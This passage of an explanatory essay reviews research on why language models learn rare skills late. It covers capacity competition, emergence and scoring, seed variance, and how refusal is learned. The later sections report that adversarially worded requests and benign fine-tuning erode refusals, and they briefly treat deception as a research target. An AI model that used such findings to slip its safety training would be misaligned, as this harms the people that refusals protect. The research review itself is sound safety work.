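Longer training did not fix the small models' poor recall. Gu and colleagues kept the mixing ratio at 20 percent and trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall stayed near zero. The 410-million-parameter model's recall was also still near zero after about 200 exposures to each biography.

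These results limit when a rule from the quantization model applies. Under that rule, a skill half as common takes twice as many steps to learn. In the 70-million-parameter model, the rule held while the mixing ratio was above about 40 percent. Below that, the training needed grew much faster. At 25 percent, the model took more than 2.9 times as long to reach 40 percent recall as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios, and more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve.

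The same effect appears when models learn a procedure instead of facts about people. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with clean worked examples of calculating one, and mixed the modified collection into web text. Models again went from failing to succeeding as the collection's share of the mix or the model's size passed a threshold. The test used randomly chosen numbers, so models had to do the calculation.

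### Competition for capacity

A model can fail to learn something it has seen 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Someone with a weight limit should take the items with the most value per kilo, and may have to leave a useful item behind. The weight limit corresponds to the model's capacity, which is the amount of information it can store, about two bits per parameter in earlier experiments. The value of a bit is how much storing it lowers the average loss.

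Let r be the mixing ratio, and let p be how often each fact comes up within the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies then lowers the average loss by r × p. This value stays the same until the model has stored them all, because all the facts are equally common. Web text is different, since the most useful patterns come first and the rest are worth less and less. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), one more bit spent there lowers the average loss by (1 − r) × αA × M^(−(α+1)). The biographies are worth storing only if

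r × p > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−(α+1))

In a small model the right-hand side is large, and every bit of capacity is better used on web text. As the model grows, the right-hand side shrinks until the two sides are equal. Beyond that size, each additional bit is better used on the biographies. Recall rises so abruptly because all the extra capacity then goes to the biographies until the model has learned them all.

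In theory, the lowest frequency at which a model of size M will learn a single fact is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies, which made up one percent of the training text and were split into 100 groups of differing frequency. For each model size, they recorded the frequency at which recall fell below 80 percent. The measured exponent was 1.152. Their fit to the loss on web text had given α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. A model ten times as large therefore learned facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times.

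They then looked at three families of published models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often the training text mentions a fact. The threshold again fell roughly as a power of model size, though at a different rate in each family.

The exponent α + 1 also appears in the quantization model, where the rarest skill that a network with N parameters learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α+1)). So the explanations based on competition for capacity and on frequency conflict less than they seem to, and the experiment supports the part of the theory about model size.

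But competition changes what "rare" means. A fact is too rare when using the same capacity for other text would lower the loss more, so the threshold depends on the rest of the corpus. A fact below the threshold is late in the sense that a larger model will learn it. The same model probably won't learn it within any practical amount of training.

The theory assumes that training uses a model's capacity as well as possible, which no real training does, and that the biographies and the web text share no information. Gu and colleagues expect a less abrupt change with real collections such as Wikipedia, where some entries are much easier to learn than others, so each piece of knowledge would have its own threshold.

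### Count and share

If the frequency of each fact matters, removing some facts should help a model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. With the full set, recall was near zero even at a mixing ratio of 30 percent, which already lowered the model's scores on general tests by about two points. When they kept a random quarter of the people, recall rose to 24 percent without an unacceptable loss of general ability. Keeping 56 percent of the people raised recall to 40 percent, but at 62.5 percent it fell to almost zero because each person appeared too rarely.

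The model also learned four times as many facts from real Wikipedia biographies when half of them were discarded. Another method was to add very short entries giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while holding the overall mixing ratio fixed. When these entries came to 30 percent of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. They find that a nearly constant number of documents can teach a model a narrow behaviour, however large the corpus, which would mean that learning depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus. But in Gu's longest runs, the number reached 3,000 with no effect.

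Both findings can hold, for two reasons. The first is that a narrow behaviour takes very little of a model's capacity to store. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million facts, each of which helps the model predict a few tokens. A set of documents that all demonstrate one behaviour teaches a single rule, and if that rule applies to every word of a long answer, storing it reduces loss a great deal for each bit of capacity used. A model can therefore learn the rule from a smaller share of the training data than it would need to learn a birth date.

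Second, developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together. Suppose both grow tenfold. A fixed number of documents then makes up a tenth of its former share of the corpus, but on Gu's figures the threshold share falls further, to between a fourteenth and a nineteenth of its former level. Documents that were just numerous enough for the small model would therefore be enough for the large one too. This extrapolates from facts to behaviours, and it doesn't cover cases where only the corpus grows. In those cases, the explanation would have to be the small size of the behaviour.

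Whether refusal is too rare to learn therefore depends partly on how many separate things a model must learn to refuse well. A model learns much less about each danger from a thousand documents on a thousand different dangers than from a thousand documents on that danger alone.

### The same order in different models

Difficulty may also matter, in addition to frequency and capacity. If some skills are harder than others regardless of the training text, models trained on different data should learn them in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) examined this with 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters.

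They ran the tasks on saved copies of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. A task counted as learned at the first copy that got more than 80 percent of it right. They compared the order of learning for all 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The models learned early to copy and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. Next they learned to change between capital and small letters, then to form plurals and verb forms, then to translate, and last to do many harder and composite tasks.

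Amber and Crystal are both 7-billion-parameter models, but Amber's training text was mostly natural language, while Crystal's included a lot of computer code. The orders in which they learned skills still had a correlation of 0.87. Frequency alone can't easily explain this unless these skills are about equally common in both kinds of text. That may well be true of copying, which is useful almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill is needed in the training text, so we can't tell from their study how much of the shared order comes from difficulty and how much from frequency.

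Composite tasks are a clearer problem for the idea that frequency alone decides when a skill is learned. Hardly any text involves translating an English word into French and writing it in capitals, yet many models learn to do so. The frequency of the whole task therefore can't decide when they learn it. More plausibly, models learn to translate and to capitalise from text that involves only one or the other, and can then combine the two skills.

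If that is how it works, models should not learn a composite task before its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. That is decent support but does not establish a firm rule, especially since ties, where a composite and its part first appeared in the same saved copy of a model, counted in its favour. All three cases where the composite came before both parts involved giving a first letter. The example for the simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple version may have been the harder one.

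The agreement between models also depends on the definition of learning. With a fixed pass mark of 50 percent, the average correlation was 0.86. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model had reached half of its own best score, the correlation dropped to 0.53, and with 80 percent of its best score, to 0.50. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task at all, which is a fair objection to the relative measure. But the fixed mark may overstate the agreement, because tasks that a model never learned all counted as tied for last, and almost no model learned certain tasks, such as those that involve spelling a word backwards. The evidence is therefore good that models become competent at these tasks in a similar order, but much weaker that they go through the same stages of improvement.

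### The domino effect

Even when more common skills are learned first, frequency may not determine how much longer the rarer ones take. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times its frequency would suggest, because progress on it sped up as soon as the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

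The cause is how the training program uses the loss to change the parameters. In the simplest method, each parameter moves in proportion to the total push on it from all the examples. If a task is ten times rarer, its push is a tenth as strong, and learning it takes about ten times as long. Many training programs instead use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent pushes on it.

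An extreme version of this idea moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the total push only to choose up or down. At first the common task pushes much harder, so it sets the direction for nearly every parameter, and the rare task makes no progress. Once the network has learned the common task, that push almost disappears and the rare task sets the directions. Since the size of the push doesn't matter, the network then learns the rare task at full speed. In a simplified mathematical model of two tasks, the time to learn the rare task levelled off at twice the time for the common one, no matter how rare it was. Adam's results lay between the two extremes.

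In the domino model, if there are many skills and their frequencies fall steeply, the network would finish learning the k-th skill at a time proportional to k. In the quantization model, that time is proportional to k^(α+1). In the earlier example with α = 0.3, the 14,400th skill is 100 times rarer than the 416th. The network learns it after 100 times as many steps in the quantization model, but only 35 times as many in the domino model.

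In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a task 100 times rarer took 42 times as long to learn. The quantization model predicts a factor of 100, and the domino model with α = 0.4 predicts 27. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different Adam settings, the settings that trained best also tended to give results between the two predictions.

The domino model would also resolve much of the problem with the exponents. It predicts that the loss falls with the same exponent in training steps as in parameters, and the two exponents in the corrected Chinchilla fit are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model fully describes scaling, and it has obvious limits. In their simulations, skills were learned one after another mainly when their frequencies fell steeply, and even then only the first few were, while later ones overlapped. A better training method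 also can't extract a fact from text that the language model hasn't read yet.

So the domino effect shortens the delay between learning common skills and rare ones without changing their order. If one skill is a thousand times rarer than another, a model may take much less than a thousand times as long to learn it.

In another simulation, the network didn't have room for all the skills, so they interfered with one another and some never developed. A few ended up worse than random guessing because the changes that helped common skills harmed them. In such a network, more training on common material could make a rare skill worse.

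### Skills built from other skills

A model can also learn one skill later than another because it has to learn the other first. Liu and colleagues also produced the domino effect with compositional multitask sparse parity, a set of parity tasks in which one depends on others.

Suppose a network has to learn the parity of 3 out of 100 bits without being told which 3. There are 161,700 possible sets. If the answer depends on 6 bits, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets, and a partial solution gives no useful hint. But suppose the training data also include two easier tasks, one using three of those six bits and the other using the remaining three. The parity of all six bits is the parity of those two results, so the six-bit task, which was close to hopeless on its own, becomes easy for a network that has learned both.

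In 2025 Michaud and two co-authors tested a task of this kind and found that a network sometimes has to train on broad data to learn a narrow skill, because the broad data supply the easier skills first. A developer who trained only on examples of the narrow skill would make that skill as frequent as possible in the data and might still see no progress.

This is a more serious challenge to the second premise than the domino effect, because it can change the order in which skills are learned. In the formula of Minniti and colleagues, a skill's difficulty κ can fall sharply once the model has learned a prerequisite, so the model may learn a rare skill made of common parts before a more common skill whose parts it lacks. Counting examples of the finished skills would then give the wrong prediction for both.

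In the same way, a model could acquire much of what refusal requires, such as recognising harm, from text in which nobody refuses anything.

### Rare, or common but hard

Michaud distinguishes between mechanisms that models learn late because they are rare and mechanisms that are common but hard to learn. He hopes the ones that matter for safety are mostly of the second kind.

Only a few web pages mention the year a small-town museum opened, and a model can't infer it from anything else it has learned. Keeping track of what each person in a story believes is a common task, but a hard one. If Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a shelf, a reader has to understand that Anna will look in the drawer. Novels, court reports and long email threads often require this, yet a small model may be as bad at it as it is at recalling the year the museum opened.

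The two failures look alike on a test but have different remedies. A fairly small model would learn the museum's date if its training data repeated the date often enough, as happened when Gu and colleagues raised the frequency of each biography. A few hundred more stories about misplaced keys would probably help little, because the model has already read a huge number of passages that call for the same skill. A larger model, a better training method or practice on simpler prerequisite skills might help. If Li is right about facts and procedures, future small models may become good at keeping track of people's beliefs, but they will not be able to store more facts like the museum's date than small models can now.

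They also differ in how easily a researcher would notice them. A random sample of fiction will contain many places where somebody has a false belief, so a weakness there will show up without anyone looking for it. A random sample of reasonable size is unlikely to mention the museum, so a tester has to think of asking about the date to discover that a model doesn't know it. The same is true of every other obscure fact that might matter.

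Michaud has good reason to hope for the second kind. If deceiving someone relies on the same mechanism as following what Anna believes, researchers can study it in ordinary text, in any model large enough to have it, without searching through millions of rarely used mechanisms for the dangerous one. But his hope is still unconfirmed, and a single behaviour may need both kinds. A model could be excellent at reading people's intentions and still help a poisoner because it had never learned the obscure fact that showed the request was dangerous.

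## Whether late skills arrive suddenly and stay unreliable

The fourth premise of the argument is that the skills a model learns late are unreliable. One reason to think so is that some abilities are reportedly missing from a whole series of models and then appear in the next one. If a skill can arrive that abruptly, a developer may not predict it, and may not get it again by repeating the same training.

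### Emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such an ability stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

In examples given by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher began to recognise toxic comments at 7.1 billion. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later managed this task at 540 billion parameters with no major change of design. Wei and colleagues do not regard these sizes as fixed, since a smaller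 model with better training text might acquire the same abilities.

### Scoring without partial credit

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

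| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

If the rows are four models of increasing size, all-or-nothing scoring makes the first two look incapable and the last two look fairly good. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers shows steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

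Small tests also make improvement look more sudden. The weakest model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has an 82 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family many more arithmetic questions, even the smallest version did better than chance. They had only four versions to test, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a gradual improvement could easily look like a jump.

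They also examined a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92 percent of these abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match (as in the table) and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model rates the right option most probable and no credit otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer. Such tasks don't require a long answer, so no probabilities multiply, but a threshold can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a score as the chance that some underlying quantity exceeds a cut-off. Suppose a smaller model has a 45 percent chance of refusing a certain harmful request, a larger one has a 55 percent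 chance, and each complies otherwise. A tester who always takes the more probable response will see the smaller model comply every time and the larger one refuse every time.

Partial credit can mislead too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. For anyone who needs the correct sum, or a program that runs, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The metric argument is therefore mostly about forecasting. A developer who tracked single-token accuracy might predict a capability, but it could still go from useless to useful within one or two generations of models.

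### Jumps that remain

Some skills still appear abruptly when researchers use a score that has no threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested copies saved during training on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. All three models scored at chance level until their average training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. The same pattern appeared when they measured the probability that a model gave to the right option, which has no threshold.

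Once the scores began to rise, they did so gradually rather than in a jump. The figure of 2.2 is also not universal. Berti and colleagues cite two models that had the same average loss but very different abilities. They also point out that the sudden learning of biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments shows up in the loss as well as in the number of facts recalled. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them.

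Even a jump that appears under both all-or-nothing and continuous scoring may not be in the ability the test is meant to measure. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the answer and express it by picking a letter from A to D. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 26 percent on the usual lettered version, about the same as guessing. They averaged 37 percent on a cloze version, which has no letters and takes the answer text the model finds most probable as its choice. So they knew a fair amount that the lettered version did not detect. A model with 13 billion parameters, trained for longer, suddenly improved on the lettered version at around 800 billion tokens, under both kinds of scoring, and from then on did better with letters than without.

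Switching to a continuous score did not remove the jump, but a small amount of practice with the test format made it appear in models trained with much less computation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among the older models, which had probably seen few test-style questions, MMLU scores rose above guessing at about 1.3 × 10^22 training operations, roughly the amount used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fine-tuning on 64,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests lowered this threshold to 5.6 × 10^20 operations, about a twentieth as many and closer to the amount used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

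Models therefore seemed to acquire the knowledge late largely because they were late to learn how to show it. Better models still have this problem. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) finds that scores still depend on whether a test uses letters or cloze questions, and that even ten worked examples in the prompt often fail to remove the difference. Before concluding that a small model lacks some piece of knowledge, a tester should give it practice with the type of question.

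### The same model, trained hundreds of times

Nearly all the graphs in this dispute show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same models repeatedly with different seeds, and their results suggest that both sides were partly right.

In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the digits written backwards and some hints about position, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size and varied the size by adding either layers or width. In a second task, with 250 seeds, they trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60.

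The smallest models all failed at the longer sums. Once the models had three layers, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums well and one that mostly could not. As the models grew further, the most common result jumped from low to high at one size, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually.

The shape of a graph with one run per size can therefore depend heavily on chance. On the counting task, the results for seed number 93 showed a sudden jump, while those for seed number 205 rose in nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings. Sharing a seed number does not link models of different sizes in any meaningful way, so each line is a series of separate random draws. Such a graph can also mislead researchers about how large a model must be to learn a skill. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did,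 so a researcher with a single unlucky run could wrongly conclude that the model was too small.

Larger models sometimes succeeded less often. On the counting task, making the models wider at first lowered the average score, because fewer runs succeeded, and later raised it. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups came only from all-or-nothing scoring. They replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and still found the two groups.

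Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers instead took Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and reset part of its final layers to random values. They then trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice practice questions. With 5 percent practice questions, most copies scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not give valid answers. With 10 percent, some copies stayed near zero and others scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around guessing level or better. A model three times as large already did so with 10 percent. The split again had a lot to do with format, since a copy could reach the upper group just by answering with a letter.

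This experiment comes closest to the question of rare skills. As the practice material became more common, the share of runs that acquired the skill rose from almost none to all. At intermediate frequencies, whether a run acquired it depended on chance. A developer could not have identified the successful runs from their ordinary loss, because the distribution of that loss across seeds had a single smooth peak.

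The last task tested grammar. To turn "The dog who can't swim can run" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's "can" to the front, not the "can't" that comes first. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on examples that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Models with three layers got around 70 percent right in most of the 80 runs, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs got everything right and a few got everything wrong. Making the training sentences more favourable to the correct rule did not eliminate the runs that got everything wrong.

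These are mostly tiny models, and resetting the top of a finished model is a weak substitute for retraining it from the beginning. Most of the tests also went beyond the models' training data. Even single-layer models that could not count to greater lengths did almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. Chance may therefore affect how a model extends a skill to new cases more than whether it learns what its training text shows directly. This would fit the examples from Wang and colleagues, in which models with different seeds learned the same tokens at about the same time.

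It would also fit the small differences that Madaan and colleagues found among their ten models. At the end of training, the standard deviation of the scores was about half a percentage point on lettered MMLU and 0.12 points on the cloze version. Averages over thousands of questions could hide large differences in single skills, though perhaps few of those skills were close to the point where luck matters.

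According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang studied two sets of published models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. Averaging may also explain this result. If the chance of acquiring a skill changes gradually with size, the average over many models would change gradually too, even if each model either had the skill or lacked it.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

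A model can also learn a skill abruptly within a single training run without a sudden drop visible in the overall loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding such events without specifying the skills in advance. At short intervals during training, the method calculates how much of the change in each token's loss came from moving the parameters in each of several directions. It then groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

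They first tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a one from the column to the right, and they tested whether the method would isolate these cases without being given carrying as a category. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by position, such as hundreds from thousands. Only 51 percent of the tokens in the best of those groups involved carrying, compared with 97 percent in the best group from the new method.

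In about 36 percent of the groups, the sharpest change came after the ordinary loss had levelled off. This figure is better evidence about timing than about suddenness, because the method finds the point where a curve bends most, and even a gentle curve has one. The groups correspond to recognisable skills, which is more convincing evidence.

In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical tasks, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss fell on one kind of noun phrase and rose slightly on a similar kind, but neither change was visible in the total loss.

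Researchers can use the method to look for the separate skills that, according to the quantization model, produce a token's smooth loss curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues have so far used it only on small models, because the calculations and the many saved copies it needs take more computing power and storage as models grow.

### Acquiring a skill and using it

The experiments with many seeds measure how often training produces a skill, not how consistently a model uses a skill it has acquired. They seem to support the fourth premise because a skill that a model is barely able to learn may be present after one run and absent after the next. But a model that has acquired the skill may use it every time. For example, one run in five might produce a model that always refuses, while every run might produce a second refusal skill that the model uses only four times in five.

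| | First skill | Second skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate over many runs | 20% | 80% |
| Refusal rate of any one model | 0% or 100% | 80% |
| Chance that ten requests to one model get at least one harmful answer | 100% or 0% | 89% |
| Chance that ten training runs give at least one model that always refuses | 89% | 0% |

(The figures assume that separate runs, and separate answers, are independent.)

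The second skill has the better average, but a developer who could do ten training runs would probably end up with a safer model by relying on the first. The developer could ask each model a few questions to find which had acquired the skill, and discard the others. Training again from a new seed would not make the second skill more reliable, and a user who kept asking would usually get a harmful answer eventually.

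Researchers also use the word "seed" for the random numbers that select a finished model's tokens. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four finished models on 876 harmful requests, varying this kind of seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Such an experiment measures how consistently a model refuses, but it can't show whether another training run would have produced a model that refuses.

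In Zhao and colleagues' grammar task, the three-layer models resembled one another, but each applied the rules inconsistently from one answer to the next. The larger six-layer models were mostly consistent in their answers, but differed between seeds in which rule they had learned. Evidence of variation between seeds therefore can't be used as evidence of variation between answers.

There is some direct evidence that rarity affects how well models can use facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall without reasoning first. Leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but they were much worse at recalling the rare ones they had stored. This is the best support for the stronger form of the fourth premise, although the paper compares rare facts with common ones and does not measure when the models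 learned them.

Common facts can be hard to use as well. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts, such as countries' capitals and official languages, through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. Once the model could reliably give a fact in one format, and could handle a second format for at least a quarter of the facts, they expected it to give that fact in the second format too. In 48 percent of 1,031 cases, it had not done so by that point. The figure was 50 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

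Some of those facts may have appeared in the second format later in training, and a model that handles a format for only a quarter of the facts has not fully mastered it. Still, Elhelo and colleagues also found that disabling small sets of components in finished models could damage recall of a fact in one format while barely affecting it in the others, so a model can evidently know something when asked in one way and not in another.

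Few of these facts are obscure, so this kind of unsteadiness is not limited to rare or late skills. If a model refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another, this may be the same weakness it has with capital cities. In that case, we could infer little from the failure about how late the model learned to refuse.

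## Refusal: rare in web text, common in safety training

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, prefer declining over answering, and produce the refusal. It can learn these from different sources. For example, a model may learn what a nerve agent does from encyclopedias and how people say no from novels, but not connect the two until a developer trains it as an assistant.

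### What a model has before safety training

Text about harm is common. News reports, court judgments and warning labels show which acts hurt people, so pretraining should give a model a rough sense of harm. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for this sense in base models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to try to separate safe web passages from unsafe ones. Adding safety material to the pretraining text from the start improved the separation only slightly, unless the material included tags marking harmful passages. Models therefore seem to learn most of this rough distinction from ordinary text.

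Assistants have to refuse questions they can't answer as well as harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, a request for a real person's private number, and harmless, answerable versions of each. For each kind of refusal, they measured how a model's internal activity differed between the prompts it refused and those it answered. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models (1 means the same direction).

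A probe trained on safety refusals also worked on 80 to 86 percent of the cases about missing knowledge, but a probe trained on missing knowledge worked on only 58 to 63 percent of the safety cases, not far above chance. Safety refusals therefore combine a general way of declining with something more specific. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so their results describe clear-cut cases.

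Some base models already refuse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found refusals in the base version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. Whether it refused depended on how its answer began, and different openings corresponded to different types of training text. In mathematics, where they examined openings most closely, supplying two neutral opening tokens raised the base model's score on a set of problems from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning had mostly made the useful opening more probable. Safety training may likewise make refusals more probable when the base model can already produce them.

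However, a base model may learn to refuse from text other than ordinary web pages. The text that Olmo 3 is trained on late in pretraining includes synthetic reasoning, 83 percent of which opens with "Okay". When Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this text, starting an answer with "Chicken" began to trigger careful reasoning. Modern pretraining data can contain a lot of assistant-style text, so pretraining and post-training are less distinct than their names suggest.

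The preference for declining is the part of refusal that a model is least likely to learn from ordinary text. On a web forum, a dangerous question may get an answer, a joke or no reply, and a base model learns to imitate any of them. A model can also lose this preference and may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 cases in which a safety-trained model received further training on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Before the extra training, a probe could rank a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8 percent of the time, and the distinction remained readable afterwards.

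### How many examples it takes

A few hundred examples are enough to make a base model refuse openly harmful requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Afterwards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests on each of two standard tests, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model complied with 1 percent on one test and none on the other. Using 2,048 safety examples instead of 256 lowered Llama's rates only slightly, to zero and 1 percent.

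Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a smaller share of safety data, adding 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples. After this training, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters refused more than 75 percent.

A 2-billion-parameter model can evidently learn quickly to refuse blatant requests. When Kim and Kim gave their 256 examples to models with 2, 3, 70 and 72 billion parameters, each model complied with between 1 and 5 percent of openly harmful requests. Lu and colleagues' smallest model, whose weaker result might suggest that only larger models learn to refuse, was smaller still, and refusals made up about 5 percent of its training examples instead of 20 percent.

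Models have more trouble refusing harmful requests that are less direct. On four tests that include adversarially worded requests, Kim and Kim's Llama and Mistral models still complied 21 and 16 percent of the time on average. The training examples had taught the models to refuse requests they could identify as harmful, but learning to identify less obvious harm takes more than a few hundred examples.

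Companies rarely publish their safety data, but some open recipes show how much developers use for safety training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe with a late stage that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that 26,706 of these pairs, about 10 percent, concern safety. The preferred safety answers average 612 tokens, much longer than a one-sentence apology. In the recipe for Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese models, 8,275 of 28,437 pairs, or 29 percent, fall under harmful requests, according to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026).

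These percentages depend on the training stage and the unit counted. In Tucano 2's earlier fine-tuning stage, preferred answers of all kinds from such pairs made up only 1.6 percent of the tokens. That is still a far larger share than assistant refusals could plausibly make up in ordinary web text.

### Why web frequency stops mattering

Suppose a behaviour appears in one web document in ten million and in one fine-tuning example in twenty. A pretraining corpus of 10 billion documents and a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples would then each contain 1,000 instances of it, but its share of the data would be 500,000 times larger in fine-tuning. If these were shares of tokens, the quantization model with α = 0.3 would put the behaviour around 84,000th in the order of learning during pretraining, and third or fourth during fine-tuning.

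The larger share matters because skills compete for a model's capacity, as biographies competed with web text in Gu and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning involves much less competition, because the model can already do most of what the ordinary examples require. It also has most of the prerequisites for refusing, so it mainly has to learn when to combine them.

Some developers concentrate the training further by computing the loss only on the assistant's answers, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag did in the safety training for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). The model then gets no training signal from predicting the users' requests.

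The argument's third premise, that refusal is rare in the training data, is therefore plausible for web text but false for post-training data. The second premise, that models learn rarer skills later, may still be true, but the relevant frequency is the one the developer chose. Some kinds of refusal can still be rare in the safety data. If 1,000 examples cover only weapons, fraud and self-harm in English, refusals on other subjects or in other languages are as rare as they were before.

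How much that matters depends on how far refusal spreads from the examples to other requests. Lu and colleagues describe the spread with a simplified rule for what happens to one prompt, x′, when a model learns to refuse another prompt, x:

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's parameters. K is high for pairs of different harmful prompts, so learning to decline one also makes the model more likely to decline others. Refusing blatantly harmful requests therefore behaves more like one widely used skill than like many separate facts about particular dangers.

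### Refusing harmless requests

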